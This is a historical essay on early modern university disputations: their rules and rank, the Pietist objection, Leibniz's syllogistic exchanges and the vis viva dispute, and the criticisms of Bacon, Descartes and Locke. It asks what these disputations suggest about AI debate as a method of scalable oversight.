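# University disputation, Pietist debate and AI oversight: did competitive argument produce better knowledge?

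## How a university disputation worked, and who the Pietists were

A disputation was a formal oral debate in which one person defended a set of theses, another attacked them, and a teacher presided. Scholz (2021), in *A Distant Reading of Legal Dissertations from German Universities*, counts it among the most common forms of teaching at European universities from the high Middle Ages to the end of the eighteenth century. Students also disputed to obtain their degrees. Around 1700 the Pietists, a Protestant reform movement in Germany, came to regard the practice as too combative for Christians.

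The question matters again because of AI debate, a proposal in AI safety research in which two AI systems argue opposite answers to a question and a less capable judge, usually a person, picks the winner. Supporters hope that people could use it for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. Universities held disputations for centuries, which seems to offer a lot of experience with a similar idea. How much of that experience applies to AI debate depends on the rules, especially who chose the claim, who had to prove it and who decided the outcome.

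### The theses and the printed sheet

In an ordinary student exercise, the professor supplied the claims. *Varauusaegsete disputatsioonide läbiviimisest, ülesehitusest ja teemadest* (Friedenthal, 2021), an Estonian study that draws mainly on the universities of Uppsala and Tartu, describes a text of numbered theses, each a short statement followed by a longer explanation. The subject often came from the lecture list. In 1694 the Tartu philosophy professor Michael Dau announced lectures on pneumatology, the branch of philosophy concerned with God, souls, angels and other immaterial beings, and within three years he had presided over three disputations on it.

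Students generally did not write what they defended. A 1606 draft of the Uppsala statutes forbade anyone to refuse a call to defend or oppose unless he had a good reason, and Friedenthal takes this as a sign that nobody expected students to compose the text. In practice, it was not always clear who the author was. Siegmund Jacob Apin, who published a handbook for collectors of disputations in 1719, complained that some professors left most of the writing to the student, and that others let a student call himself the author when he was not. In the mid-eighteenth century Petrus Ekerman, professor of rhetoric at Uppsala, charged 200 riksdaler to write a disputation. He presided over 516 of them and built a fine house with the money, and by the standards of the time he was doing nothing wrong. For German law faculties, Scholz thinks it fair to assume that the presiding professor had at least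 a strong influence on most texts. A professor could publish cheaply if he found a student willing to pay the printer.

So the defender often argued for somebody else's opinion. The English minister Isaac Watts wrote in *The Improvement of the Mind* (1741) that the student who defended usually had to maintain "the supposed truth, that is, the tutor's opinion", while the rest of the class looked for arguments against it.

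The theses then went to the dean of the faculty, who checked that they contained nothing absurd, improper or contrary to the faith. Under the 1606 draft, the approved text was posted on the faculty door. The Uppsala statutes of 1626, which Tartu and Turku copied, required the disputant to have it printed and to hand out copies in the university church a week ahead, which let opponents and audience prepare. According to Friedenthal, a typical print run was under a hundred copies, and at Tartu early in the century the text was 16 to 24 pages long. The title page carried the professor's name in the largest type and the student's name in smaller type below it. The sheets for ordinary exercises did not name the opponent.

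About 100,000 printed disputations survive from seventeenth-century Germany and Scandinavia. They record the position the professor wanted defended but very little of the attack on it, so readers usually can't tell what the opponents argued or whether the defence was any good.

### In the hall

The presiding professor, called the praeses, opened with a few words and invited the opponents to begin. There was always one respondent, the student who defended, but he might face several opponents, each of whom had up to an hour. The rules required opponents to put their arguments in syllogisms and deliver them from memory in a loud, clear voice. Students had to attend, and sat by class so that someone could note the absentees. The university also invited educated townspeople and influential citizens.

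The praeses was, in modern terms, both a referee and a coach, two jobs that are hard to combine. According to Olof Unonius, a professor of logic at Uppsala who wrote in 1642 on the conduct of disputations, the praeses kept both parties within bounds and stopped insults, interruptions and digressions. The praeses could also help the respondent, but only on certain occasions, by correcting a slip or explaining a hard question.

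The respondent and opponent kept their roles throughout. Unonius warned that the defender must not turn attacker, and Watts gave English students a similar rule, adding that neither side could change the question once both had agreed on it. Dau advised matching students of roughly equal ability, to avoid an embarrassing "war of pygmies and cranes". The tone was supposed to be friendly, but when Dau presided over a disputation on natural law, the senior theology professor, Olaus Moberg, threw the printed text on the floor, stormed out and complained to the rector.

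The way disputations ended changed over time. In the medieval form, according to Bas's *The Arts of Fighting and of Scholastic Dispute*, the master posed a question, one student answered, and a second objected. The master, who was the best informed, then gave his own solution, the *determinatio*, and usually replied to the objections. Watts describes a looser ending, in which the exchange of syllogisms and answers continued until the objector had no more to say. The next student then took over, and so on up to the most senior. Friedenthal reports that at Uppsala and Tartu, the praeses decided whether the parties had answered every question adequately.

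The person who ruled on the outcome of a disputation had often written the theses himself, and he knew more about the subject than either student. In AI debate, the judge is supposed to know less than the debaters.

### Concede, deny, distinguish

The method centered on a small set of permitted replies. John of St. Thomas, a seventeenth-century Dominican philosopher, gives a clear account for beginners in *The Art of Scholastic Disputation* (English edition 2005).

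The opponent begins with a syllogism, an argument in which a conclusion follows from two premises. In John's example, the major premise is that nobody should embrace what opposes true human virtue, the minor premise is that a life of pleasure opposes it, and the conclusion is that nobody should embrace such a life. In a real disputation the conclusion would contradict the respondent's thesis.

The respondent first repeats the whole argument aloud, adding nothing, while he works out what is wrong with it. Then he takes the premises one at a time. He may concede a true premise, deny a false one, or distinguish an ambiguous one, which means naming two senses of a word and accepting the premise in only one of them. John also allows the reply "let it pass" for a premise that has no bearing on the conclusion, but wants students to use it rarely. Finally, if the conclusion does not follow from the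 premises, the respondent denies the consequence.

These replies cover the logical possibilities. If the argument is valid and its conclusion contradicts the thesis, the premises and the thesis cannot all be true. A respondent who concedes both premises and the inference has therefore lost. To keep the thesis, he must reject a premise, show that it is true only in a sense that no longer yields the conclusion, or find a fault in the inference.

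The respondent could deny a premise without explaining why. John tells him to give reasons only if someone asks for them, and to leave the entire burden of proof to the opponent. The opponent could not repeat himself or move to a new objection. Watts says he must make the denied proposition "the conclusion of his next syllogism", because he had offered it as a ground for his conclusion, and a ground that the other side rejects cannot support anything until somebody supports it in turn.

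The new syllogism brings two new premises, and the respondent may deny one of those as well, so in principle the exchange can go on for ever. The opponent can end it by reaching something the respondent has already granted, or by driving him into an absurdity. Watts mentions both methods, though he preferred objections that came from the nature of the question itself. John adds that the opponent should follow a single line of proof down towards its principles instead of switching between several. When students did all this well, it pushed the dispute towards the one premise on which the two sides disagreed.

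### A worked example: Leibniz on evil

The philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, in *This is the best of all possible worlds*, an excerpt from his *Theodicy* of 1710, shows the mechanism at work. The excerpt comes from an appendix called "Summary of the Controversy Reduced to Formal Arguments". The book defends God's justice and goodness against the objection that the world contains evil, and in the appendix Leibniz writes both parts. His opponent opens like this:

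- Anyone who fails to choose the best course lacks power, knowledge or goodness.
- God failed to choose the best course when he created this world.
- So God lacked power, knowledge or goodness.

Leibniz denies the minor premise, the second line. He gives no reason. The opponent now has to prove that line, and does it with a prosyllogism, an argument whose conclusion serves as a premise in another:

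- Anyone who makes a thing with evil in it, when he could have made it without evil or left it unmade, fails to choose the best course.
- God made a world like that.
- So God failed to choose the best course.

The last line is the premise that Leibniz had denied, as the rule requires. This time he concedes the minor premise, that there is evil in the world and that God could have made a world without it or no world at all. He denies the major. He remarks that he could stop there and ask for its proof, as he could have in a disputation hall, but he goes on to give a reason. An evil may come with a greater good, as when a general prefers a great victory with a slight wound to no wound and no victory.

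After two rounds, the disagreement has narrowed from God's power, knowledge and goodness to one general claim. Both sides now accept that the world contains evil God could have avoided, but they disagree about whether a perfect chooser may accept an avoidable evil for the sake of something better. The disputation form is attractive because a free conversation about God and evil might take an evening to get that far, or never get there. But once the parties have isolated the claim, the form gives them no way to settle it except another syllogism.

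The second objection in the appendix shows how the burden of proof works. The opponent argues that intelligent creatures contain more evil than good, and that the same therefore holds for all of God's work. Leibniz denies both premises. Against the first, he suggests that the glory of the blessed may exceed the misery of the damned, even if the damned are more numerous, and that there may be countless other rational beings about whom the opponent can prove nothing. He openly relies on the principle that one may assume a thing is possible until somebody proves it is not. This is a correct defence, because the opponent claimed to have a proof and does not have one, but it doesn't establish whether the universe holds more good than evil.

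In a third objection in the same appendix, the opponent argues that punishment is always unjust because all sin is necessary. Sin is necessary, on this argument, because every event is predetermined and everything predetermined is necessary. Leibniz replies that "necessary" has two senses. An event may be bound to happen whatever a person wills, or it may be certain to happen because the person will choose it. He says that only the first kind of necessity would make punishment unjust, and that predetermined actions do not have it. Whether or not his reply is convincing, to answer the objection he had to say which kind of necessity he meant.

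Elsewhere in the *Theodicy*, Leibniz likens the defender to a besieged commander whom the attacker must dislodge from his fortifications. The comparison is apt, and it implies that a successful defence proves rather little. The thesis has survived particular objections from one opponent, who may have been young and badly prepared, but it could still be false. A successful attack proves more, if the respondent conceded the premises because they were true and not because he was tired or outclassed.

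### Practice disputations and degree disputations

Universities held public disputations for several purposes. A practice disputation (*pro exercitio*) was part of teaching, and a degree disputation (*pro gradu*) was required for graduation. Scholars held another kind (*pro loco*) to qualify for a post. Before any of these, students rehearsed in private under a professor. The Uppsala statutes of 1626 advised against printing the rehearsals, partly to spare students the expense.

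Friedenthal finds that practice disputations make up the largest share of the printed sheets. They mostly repeated what textbooks said about general topics such as goodness, the soul or the four elements. Apin called such material twice-boiled cabbage. In 1633 the Tartu theologian Georg Mancelius published fifteen of his private disputations as a schoolbook, which suggests that he regarded their contents as settled. A student who defended one of these theses showed that he had understood the lectures and could argue for a position in Latin under pressure.

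Candidates often did not write the text they defended in a degree disputation, even though their own competence was at stake. Students needed the disputation to graduate, which gave professors like Ekerman their market. Universities did not strictly require candidates to write their own texts until the nineteenth century. Performance in the hall may have been a better test than the printed text, though the audience had little to compare it with.

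Many printed disputations end with *corollaria*, extra questions that often had nothing to do with the main subject, and Friedenthal suspects that in some places the real debate was about these rather than the main text. Johannes Erici Stregnensis, a professor at Tartu, ended a disputation on the nature of philosophy with a handful of them, including the claims that optics belongs under geometry and that the devil cannot turn a man into a wolf. Apin says that authors often added them so that opponents could use up their hour. At Leipzig they became compulsory.

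In both kinds, the university was mainly examining the respondent. The praeses judged how well the student answered, so the result depended on the student's ability and did not show whether the thesis was true. Professors could still use the occasion to try out ideas. Scholz observes that jurists tested arguments and took up new subjects in their dissertations, which were the main channel for legal scholarship until journals replaced them in the second half of the eighteenth century.

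### Orthodoxy, Pietism and Halle

Most of the German universities discussed here were Lutheran. The term "Lutheran orthodoxy" refers to the official doctrine of the seventeenth-century Lutheran churches and the theologians who defended it. These theologians based their teaching on the Augsburg Confession of 1530 and the Book of Concord of 1580, and believed that Catholics and Calvinists taught dangerous errors. Future pastors had to be able to refute both groups, so theology students practised disputation, and their professors engaged in "controversy", which meant arguing in print through pamphlets and replies.

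Pietism developed within this church in the last third of the century. Its followers held that correct doctrine was worth little without personal devotion and a changed life, and they met in small groups to read the Bible and pray. Most of them accepted Lutheran teaching, but they thought the church spent too much effort defending it and too little living by it.

Philipp Jakob Spener (1635–1705) gave the movement its programme. He was the senior Lutheran pastor in Frankfurt am Main, where he began holding devotional meetings in 1670. His short book *Pia Desideria* ("Pious Wishes") of 1675 proposed reforms for the church and for the training of its ministers.

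August Hermann Francke (1663–1727) founded institutions to put the programme into practice. As a young lecturer at Leipzig, he ran Bible classes that attracted crowds of students, but the theology faculty was hostile to them and he had to leave the city in 1690. In 1692 he moved to Halle, in Brandenburg territory, where he founded an orphanage and a large group of schools. He also taught at the university and warned his students about the spiritual dangers of controversy.

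The University of Halle opened officially in 1694 under the patronage of the Elector of Brandenburg. Pietists dominated its theology faculty, while the jurist Christian Thomasius made it a centre of the early German Enlightenment. In the catalogue of seventeenth-century legal dissertations that Scholz analysed, Halle becomes prominent almost as soon as it opens. The university that Pietists shaped most therefore continued to hold disputations, at least in law. In 1711 Thomasius presided there over a disputation whose thesis, given in its title, was that fear of ghosts does not entitle a tenant to give up a lease.

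Friedenthal, citing Apin's handbook of 1719, reports that Pietists had become critical of disputation by that time because they thought such combat unsuitable for a true Christian. Their objection was to what arguing does to the people who argue. They were not claiming that disputation gave wrong answers, or that another kind of debate would give better ones.

### What "better knowledge" can mean

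People who praise or condemn disputation are often talking about different things. "Better knowledge" has at least three relevant meanings, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to another.

"Better knowledge" may mean more reliable verdicts. In that sense, disputation worked if the theses that survived it were true more often than the theses that fell. Without that comparison, verdicts can look reliable even when the debate contributed nothing. Suppose a faculty puts up a hundred theses, ninety-five of them true because they come from a sound textbook, and the respondent always wins. The verdict "upheld" is then right 95 per cent of the time, but the disputations haven't separated true theses from false ones, and anyone could have done as well by trusting the textbook. To show that the arguing helped, one would have to know how often false theses lost and what the judge would have thought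 without hearing the debate. Both require ground truth, an answer that somebody knows independently of the debate.

People who say disputation produced better knowledge may also mean that it trained better arguers. A student who has spent three years denying minor premises and drawing distinctions probably gets quicker at spotting a bad inference, though he may also become quarrelsome. Any benefit stays with the student after the disputation ends. It does not depend on whether the theses were true, and stale theses might train him as well as new ones. Jurists valued disputation partly because they thought it prepared students to plead in court.

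The remaining possibility is that disputations produced new findings, meaning claims or distinctions that nobody had made before and that later scholars had reason to keep. It is hard to know whether the arguing deserves credit for these. A professor might work out an idea alone and print it as a set of theses because that was the cheapest way to publish. The disputation would then have spread the idea without helping to discover it. Stronger evidence would be a case in which an objection made somebody change the claim.

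Supporters of AI debate mainly want it to help a judge who knows less than the debaters reach the right answer more often than the same judge would by a simpler method. Evidence that disputation sharpened students, or that good ideas first appeared in printed theses, would not show that it helped judges in this way. The most useful historical cases would be disputes in which a judge gave a ruling and somebody later established the answer by other means. University exercises supply few such cases, because nobody could independently check theses on subjects such as angels.

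## The case that disputation tested and improved knowledge

Francis Bacon and René Descartes both dismissed disputation, either as the wrong tool for inquiry or as one that scholars had spoiled by misuse. Universities kept holding disputations for more than a century after them, and many scholars after 1650 still valued the practice and wrote at length about how to do it well. The strongest version of their argument is that a well-run disputation exposes errors that an author working alone would miss. Several recent historians have also found more value in the practice than its critics did.

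### Heereboord, Thomasius and the manuals

The Dutch philosopher Adriaan Heereboord was one of disputation's keenest defenders. He became reader in logic at Leiden in 1640 and, two years later, deputy dean of a theological college there under the very orthodox Jacobus Revius (Verbeek and Nolan, 2016, *Heereboord, Adriaan (1613–1661)*). According to MDWiki's *Adriaan Heereboord*, he sympathised with Descartes and clashed with Revius almost at once. In 1648 he published a speech on the right way to dispute in philosophy. He argued that disputation was the ideal setting for debating the truth because it is a dialogue, and dialogue suits the weighing of arguments.

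Someone writing a treatise chooses which objections to answer and how strongly to state them, and he will tend to pick the ones he can handle. In a disputation, the opponent chooses the objections, and the respondent has to say aloud which premise he rejects, so he can't quietly pass over an awkward one. A listener who would never have found the weak point himself may still recognise it when the opponent presses on it. This explains how disputation could expose weak arguments, but it doesn't show how often disputation found the truth.

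Jakob Thomasius, who taught Leibniz and was the father of the Halle jurist Christian Thomasius, wrote in 1670 on the proper way to refute objections. A disputation still counted as good if the respondent overcame every objection, but he could do so by bad means. He could invent a distinction that nobody would accept outside the hall, or deny an obvious truth and leave the opponent to prove it before time ran out. Judging a disputation only by the number of unanswered objections rewards both tricks, so a defender of disputation needs to explain what makes an answer good.

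Logic supplies part of that account. *The Logic of Leibniz* (Couturat, 2012), first published in French in 1901, explains a method called regression, which Leibniz learned from Thomasius and which goes back to the sixteenth-century logician Petrus Ramus. If the conclusion of a valid syllogism is false and one of its premises is true, the other premise must be false. For example, an opponent might argue that all professors are learned and that Caspar is a professor, so Caspar is learned. A respondent who grants that Caspar is a professor but denies that he is learned has committed himself to the claim that some professors are not learned. Leibniz used regression to derive some kinds of syllogism from others, but it also describes exactly the position of a respondent, whose denials commit him to further claims that anyone in the room can work out.

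Earlier textbooks had mostly addressed the students who were to defend or oppose. Andreas Prückner (1656), Johann Paul Felwinger (1659) and Johann Christian Hebenstreit (1717) gave much more detailed rules for the praeses. Prückner thought such rules necessary to prevent bickering and wasted time, and to sharpen judgment. All three evidently believed that two sides and a few logical rules would not produce a useful exchange without someone to keep order.

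In 1646 Friedrich Dedekind, a professor of logic and ethics at Greifswald on the Baltic coast, had his students defend six sets of theses on the art of disputing, which together made a textbook. He published another in 1666 and a shorter version for teaching in 1675. Marti reports in *Ars disputandi und Rhetorik in frühneuzeitlicher Disputationsliteratur des Ostseeraums* that Dedekind told students to avoid bombast and polemical sharpness, to be moderate and to use syllogisms. Dedekind regarded the art as a servant of theology, and he drew his lessons from the Regensburg colloquy of 1601, where Lutheran and Catholic theologians had debated. He wanted to train future controversialists already committed to one side, rather than impartial inquirers.

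### What historians have found

Gindhart and Kundert (2010) argue in *Einleitung*, the introduction to a volume of conference papers, that early modern disputations played a considerable part in negotiating new scientific ideas, including the question of how new knowledge replaced old. They call the common picture of students drilling old book-learning one-dimensional. Historians long paid disputation little attention, and the pair's confidence comes largely from better catalogues. By 2010 the catalogue of seventeenth-century German printing listed about 56,000 dissertations, and a database of legal dissertations and related writings from the sixteenth to the eighteenth century had reached some 31,500 titles. With this material, historians can follow a subject over decades instead of judging the whole practice by a few dull examples.

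Medicine is a good example. According to Gindhart and Kundert, German medical disputations in the sixteenth century mostly dealt with the opinions of ancient authorities, above all Galen. In later ones, disputants drew more on experience and appealed to contemporary authorities at centres such as Padua and Leiden. Professors also used disputations to present and promote their own research. Gindhart and Kundert also consider disputation an important form of early modern research in law.

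So scholars certainly debated new ideas in disputations. It is harder to say whether the objections raised there affected the ideas' success, because detailed records of the oral exchange are extremely rare, as Marti points out. One exception is a set of minutes from a series of disputations on physiology and pathology held at Leiden in 1604.

Handwritten university records and student notebooks from Central Europe between 1580 and 1660 provide a little further evidence, and they show a difference between the confessions. Disputations at Catholic and Jesuit institutions served more to review the week's material, and less depended on the respondent's performance. Protestant disputations played a notable role in the exchange of scientific knowledge. Students and professors carried information between their home regions and the university centres, and texts sometimes moved from print into notebooks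 or from notebooks into print along the way. This is valuable evidence that disputation spread knowledge beyond one lecture room, but mistaken theories could have spread the same way and would also appear in the notebooks.

The most favourable account of theological disputation is Appold's *Orthodoxie als Konsensbildung* (2004), a history of disputation at Luther's own university, Wittenberg, between 1570 and 1710. Drawing on newly discovered sources, Appold stresses the intellectual freedom and diversity of the university's academic culture. In his account, theologians used disputation to reach a doctrinal consensus that Lutherans could defend intellectually. Lutherans needed this consensus because their church extended over many territories and had no pope to settle disagreements.

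Building a consensus by argument is a greater achievement than imposing one. Repeated objections are likely to rid a doctrine of its clumsiest wording and plainest contradictions. But the disputants at Wittenberg were mostly Lutherans who had already accepted the same confession. They could reach a consensus that was coherent, carefully worded and still wrong about the points that divided them from Catholics and Calvinists. Appold's findings are therefore strong evidence against the charge of mere repetition, but much weaker evidence that the doctrines were true.

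Gindhart and Kundert report that early modern university statutes forbade the parties to a disputation to agree. But the respondent and the opponent had to stay opposed for only one session, and the faculty may still have converged over years of sessions, as professors dropped formulations that had proved hard to defend. This explanation is a guess, but if it is right, the ban was useful because it kept students from giving up an objection out of politeness.

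The ban also had drawbacks. Students and authors in every field of learning argued over the popular question of whether men or women were better, and the rules did not let anyone answer that they were equal. Gindhart and Kundert think that this habit of arguing in paired opposites did much to promote the idea of two contrasting sexes, long before anatomists took it up. If so, a disputation could influence what people believed by limiting the answers they could give, whatever the merits of the arguments. Disputants were also barred from questioning certain principles. Donald Felipe's chapter in the same volume covers how handbook authors discussed which principles these were and what still needed proof.

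### Leibniz puts the dispute on paper

Much of what went wrong in university disputations came from their being held aloud. People spoke fast, in Latin, from memory, and the best evidence of what they had said was lost when they stopped. Leibniz saw how much would change if the parties wrote everything down and kept strictly to the form of disputation.

The moves stay the same as in the hall, but a third person can go through the papers at leisure. He does not need to be an expert to check whether each conclusion follows from its premises, whether each new syllogism proves the premise just denied, and whether anybody has changed the subject. Couturat quotes Leibniz's view that the logic of syllogisms is "truly demonstrative, just like arithmetic or geometry", and that the form contains "a type of infallibility". Leibniz added that one must know how to use it well and have the opportunity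 to do so, which he admitted was not always the case.

Leibniz's own early work shows why checking matters. In 1666, aged nineteen, he tried to work out every valid kind of syllogism and arrived at twenty-four. In doing so, he wrongly argued that "some A is not B" implies "some B is not A". Some animals are not dogs, but every dog is an animal. Couturat found the fault in the supposed proof more than two centuries later, from its three lines alone. Leibniz also listed a kind of syllogism that does not exist, and corrected that mistake himself in a journal in 1691. He had in turn refuted a new kind of syllogism proposed by his teacher Thomasius. An error in a written argument in strict form can go unnoticed for a long time, but a reader who knows nothing else about the author's reasoning can still find it, which is also the appeal of today's machine-checked proofs.

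The reader can check only the inference in this way, because the form does not settle whether the premises are true. On Dascal's reading in *Leibniz's two-pronged dialectic*, Leibniz did not think strict form was enough. Dascal contrasts Leibniz's familiar "hard" rationality, associated with replacing discussion by calculation, with a "soft" rationality that Dascal considers just as central.

### The exchange with Papin over the measure of force

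Leibniz could cite one success of his own. He and the French physicist Denis Papin, a defender of Descartes's mechanics, had been arguing without understanding each other. They then put their arguments into syllogisms. According to Couturat, who cites a letter Leibniz wrote to Gabriel Wagner in 1696, they agreed after the twelfth or thirteenth syllogism. Leibniz's papers include a summary of the formal dispute that runs to the thirteenth.

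The quarrel was about how to measure the force of a moving body. Descartes had said that God always preserves the same total "quantity of motion" in the world, which Descartes calculated as a body's size multiplied by its speed, or roughly *mv*. Leibniz attacked this in 1686 with an argument that Shimony sets out in *Leibniz and the vis viva controversy*. The argument depends on the assumptions that a falling body gains exactly the force required to raise it back to where it started, and that raising one pound by four yards takes the same force as raising four pounds by one yard.

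Now let a one-pound body fall four yards and a four-pound body fall one yard. By the two assumptions, they have equal force when they reach the bottom. Galileo had shown that speed grows with the square root of the height fallen, so the lighter body is moving twice as fast. In simple units:

| Body | Mass | Height fallen | Speed at the bottom | Mass × speed | Mass × speed squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
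| Lighter | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Heavier | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The forces are equal but the quantities of motion are not, so Leibniz concluded that Descartes had used the wrong measure of force. In 1695 he explicitly stated his own measure, mass times speed squared (*mv²*), and called it *vis viva*, "living force".

The inference is sound, so a follower of Descartes would have to dispute the premises. He could fairly ask why force should depend on the height to which a body can rise. The lighter body takes twice as long to fall as the heavier one. Multiplying weight by the time for which it acts gives 1 × 2 for the lighter body and 4 × 1 for the heavier, the figures in the *mv* column. Multiplying weight by distance gives 4 for both, as Leibniz wanted. In 1743 the French mathematician Jean d'Alembert declared arguments over the measure of force useless in mechanics, because *mv* reflects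 a force acting over time, *mv²* reflects a force acting over distance, and both are real and measurable.

A scholastic respondent could always have given the right reply, which was to distinguish two senses of "force". Shimony shows that Leibniz, in papers from the 1690s that were not published until the nineteenth century, accepted that nature conserves both quantities, provided that motions in opposite directions count as cancelling out. He worked through a head-on collision between a body of mass 3 and speed 2 and another of mass 2 and speed 3. Each has an *mv* of 6, so they can bring each other to a halt, although their living forces are 12 and 18. He explained that the missing 30 units of living force had passed into the small parts of the bodies, which physicists would now describe as heat. In public he argued only for his own measure, and Shimony thinks he could have spared his contemporaries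 and successors much of the trouble by being open about this.

The exchange with Papin therefore had a limited result. It ended a misunderstanding between two able men, which was valuable, but their agreement was temporary, and other people carried on the wider dispute for decades. The syllogisms alone may not have produced the agreement. Leibniz and Papin also used thought experiments, which gave them something in common to reason about despite their different philosophies of nature. The account of the agreement comes from Leibniz, who had a stake in it. Papin also drew up a synopsis of the controversy, and Leibniz wrote on it that it did not state the positions and reasons accurately enough.

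Unlike most subjects of disputation, this one has an answer that later physicists could check. Leibniz was right that Descartes's quantity, which ignored direction, does not stay constant. But Christiaan Huygens, John Wallis and Christopher Wren had already exposed Descartes's mistakes in 1668 and 1669, when they sent the Royal Society papers on colliding bodies. The work of Huygens and Wren also implied that *mv²* stays the same when perfectly elastic bodies collide. Leibniz knew these papers well. The main discovery therefore came from the study of collisions, before anyone argued the question in syllogisms.

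### From finding the truth to teaching the method

The most serious difficulty for the defenders is that disputation was changing. During the Reformation, scholars had disputed over questions they urgently wanted to settle. By the seventeenth century, students did most of the disputing. In the decades after Heereboord's speech, disputation became less a way to establish the truth and increasingly a way to learn how to establish it. Students practised in the hall for scholarly disputes they might later take part in, while the real ones took place elsewhere. Degree disputations tested ideas even less well, since faculties tended to avoid any controversy that might endanger the candidate.

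Professors continued to attack each other through disputations, but the person under attack was usually absent. A professor had his student defend theses against a colleague at another university, and the colleague arranged his own disputation in reply. Reformers such as Heereboord rightly disliked this. He valued disputation because someone was present who could answer back, and a nineteen-year-old opponent told to speak for an absent scholar could not do that as well as the scholar himself.

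A defender can reply that learning the method helps people find the truth, because those who know how to isolate a disputed premise will do it in letters and books as well as in the hall. Leibniz, a pupil of Thomasius, did this with Papin. The reply has some merit, but it moves the credit from the disputation to what its former students did later, when they chose their own questions, had time to think and faced opponents who believed what they argued.

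This objection does little to weaken the claim that disputation trained better arguers, since by the later seventeenth century many disputations were meant as training. Nobody compared disputing students with students taught some other way, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The objection does more to weaken the claim that disputation produced new findings. Disputations spread new medical and legal ideas and probably improved the wording of theological ones, but clear cases of an objection in the hall leading to a discovery are hard to find.

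Hardly any evidence supports the claim that disputation produced reliable verdicts. Gindhart and Kundert list a formally open ending among the features that most clearly set disputation apart from other kinds of academic performance and writing. When a session ended without a ruling on the question, there was no verdict to check later against the truth.

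## The case that disputation protected rank and accepted doctrine

A disputation that ended without a ruling could still leave one party looking foolish. Francis Bacon, René Descartes and John Locke all thought disputants cared more about avoiding embarrassment than about finding out who was right. Historians of universities have since argued that faculties arranged disputations so that nobody important could lose.

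### Why disputants learned to win

In *Some Thoughts Concerning Education* (1693), Locke told gentlemen not to let their sons take up disputing, or even admire it in others. In his account, the opponent never accepts an answer and the respondent never yields to an argument, because either would then pass for "a poor baffled wretch". The rules made it easy to hold out, since an opponent could always look for another middle term (the term that links the two premises of a syllogism) and a respondent could always draw another distinction, whether or not it made sense.

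A respondent who realises halfway through that his thesis is false will lose face in front of his teachers and fellow students if he admits it. He will probably deny the next premise instead, because the opponent then has to find another proof before his hour runs out. The audience learns little from his refusal to yield, since he would behave the same way whether the objection was good or bad. Locke also feared that the habit would outlast the exercise, and that a young man trained this way might decide there was "no such thing as truth to be sought, but only victory".

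Descartes had made a similar complaint in 1637, when he explained why he did not intend to publish his physics during his lifetime. He wrote that critics had rarely helped him find his mistakes, because he had already thought of almost every relevant objection. He had also never seen a school disputation uncover a previously unknown truth. When everyone wants to win, he thought, they work hard to make their own side look probable and neglect to weigh the reasons on both sides. He added that long experience as "good pleaders" does not make people better judges.

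The remark about pleaders is a serious objection to the claim that disputation trained good thinkers, since practice at defending a position may not improve the ability to choose between positions. Descartes's report that almost all his critics were less rigorous than he was deserves less weight, because he may just have been hard to persuade.

Both philosophers still wanted opponents. Descartes invited readers to send objections to his publisher, and promised to try to print them with his replies so that others could compare the two. Locke recommended that a boy learn to reason by reading the English theologian William Chillingworth, whose best-known book is a long reply to a Jesuit. They objected to live contests in which conceding a point brought disgrace. We do not know how often students behaved as badly as Locke describes. He gives no cases, and the printed theses would not show when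 a student had honestly given way.

### How a dispute came to an end

Locke had distrusted disputation for years. In his 1677 essay *Of Study*, he advised readers to avoid the "maze of words and phrases" that people had invented to teach "the art of disputing". In *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding*, first published around 1690, he suggested that the need to end disputes had also distorted scholars' idea of knowledge.

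Locke began with maxims that scholars treated as the foundations of the sciences, such as "what is, is" and the rule that nothing can both exist and not exist at once. He could not find any science built on them. Isaac Newton, for example, had reached his results by finding intermediate steps that connected one idea with another. Locke guessed that the maxims owed their prestige to the universities, which had made disputation "the touchstone of men's abilities" and awarded victory to whoever had the last word. Because two skilled disputants could argue forever, the universities adopted a few propositions that everyone accepted, and a disputant who had to deny one of them lost. Students, he suggested, came to believe that knowledge started from these propositions because arguments always stopped at them.

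Locke's best example is about empty space. Descartes held that a body is nothing but extension, meaning that it takes up room. On that definition, a space without any body in it is a contradiction, so there can be no vacuum. Someone who holds that a body must also be solid can treat space and body as different things, and prove from the same maxims that a vacuum is possible. Each conclusion depends on the definition of "body", and neither proof establishes whether empty space exists, a question Locke left to the senses.

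A dispute that stops at a maxim could therefore end in either answer. But a competent respondent could already prevent this by distinguishing the two senses of "body", so the example counts more against careless disputation than against the rules. It also supports Locke's own narrower point that showing a man he is wrong is different from giving him the truth. Locke accepted that maxims could help with the first by exposing contradictions.

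### Small objections and settled doctrines

In *The Advancement of Learning* (1605), Bacon called "contentious learning" one of three diseases of scholarship. He described the medieval scholastics as clever men with plenty of leisure and few books, who spun "cobwebs of learning" out of their own minds. In his account, they framed objections to every assertion and a solution to every objection, but the solutions were mostly "not confutations, but distinctions", and each distinction raised a new question.

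Bacon compared a science to a bundle of sticks, which is strong when tied together but easy to break one stick at a time. He thought the way the parts of a science support each other was the proper answer to most small objections. A method of attacking each claim separately will make good theories look weak.

Bacon was right that nobody should abandon a well-supported theory over one awkward objection. But a false theory can also be coherent, and an isolated objection may be the first sign that it is wrong. Distinctions are also more useful than Bacon allowed. The answer to the quarrel over the measure of force was that "force" had two senses. Bacon thought the scholastics would have become "excellent lights" if they had read and observed more widely, so part of his complaint was about what they argued over rather than how they argued.

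Bacon wrote in *The New Organon* (1620) that universities arranged their lectures and exercises so that an uncommon thought could hardly occur to anyone. Scholars who disagreed with the approved authors, he said, were denounced as troublemakers, and their careers suffered. He thought universities had applied a caution that belonged to politics, where even a good change is risky because government rests on authority and reputation. New work in the arts and sciences should be welcome, he argued, because they rest on demonstration.

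If Bacon was right, the problem began before the disputation itself. Objections can test only the theses that somebody dares to propose, and at Uppsala the dean checked theses in advance for anything contrary to the faith. However, Bacon's description fits the German medical disputations of the sixteenth century better than the later ones, which made more use of experience.

### Rank in the disputation hall

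The furniture at Oxford disputations reflected rank. The University of Oxford's *The method for debating questions* reproduces an engraving of 1675 that shows a lectern on a raised platform for each of the two speakers. The praeses sat between them on a higher platform, and the audience stood.

Candidates and faculties both had reason to keep degree disputations calm. The candidate wanted his degree, and his public failure would have embarrassed the faculty that had let him come forward. A degree often formally recognized that a man belonged among the learned, and was little indication of what he had achieved. Faculties therefore kept these occasions formal and avoided controversies that might harm the candidate. If everyone knows beforehand that a candidate will pass, they learn almost nothing about him from the result, and even less about his theses.

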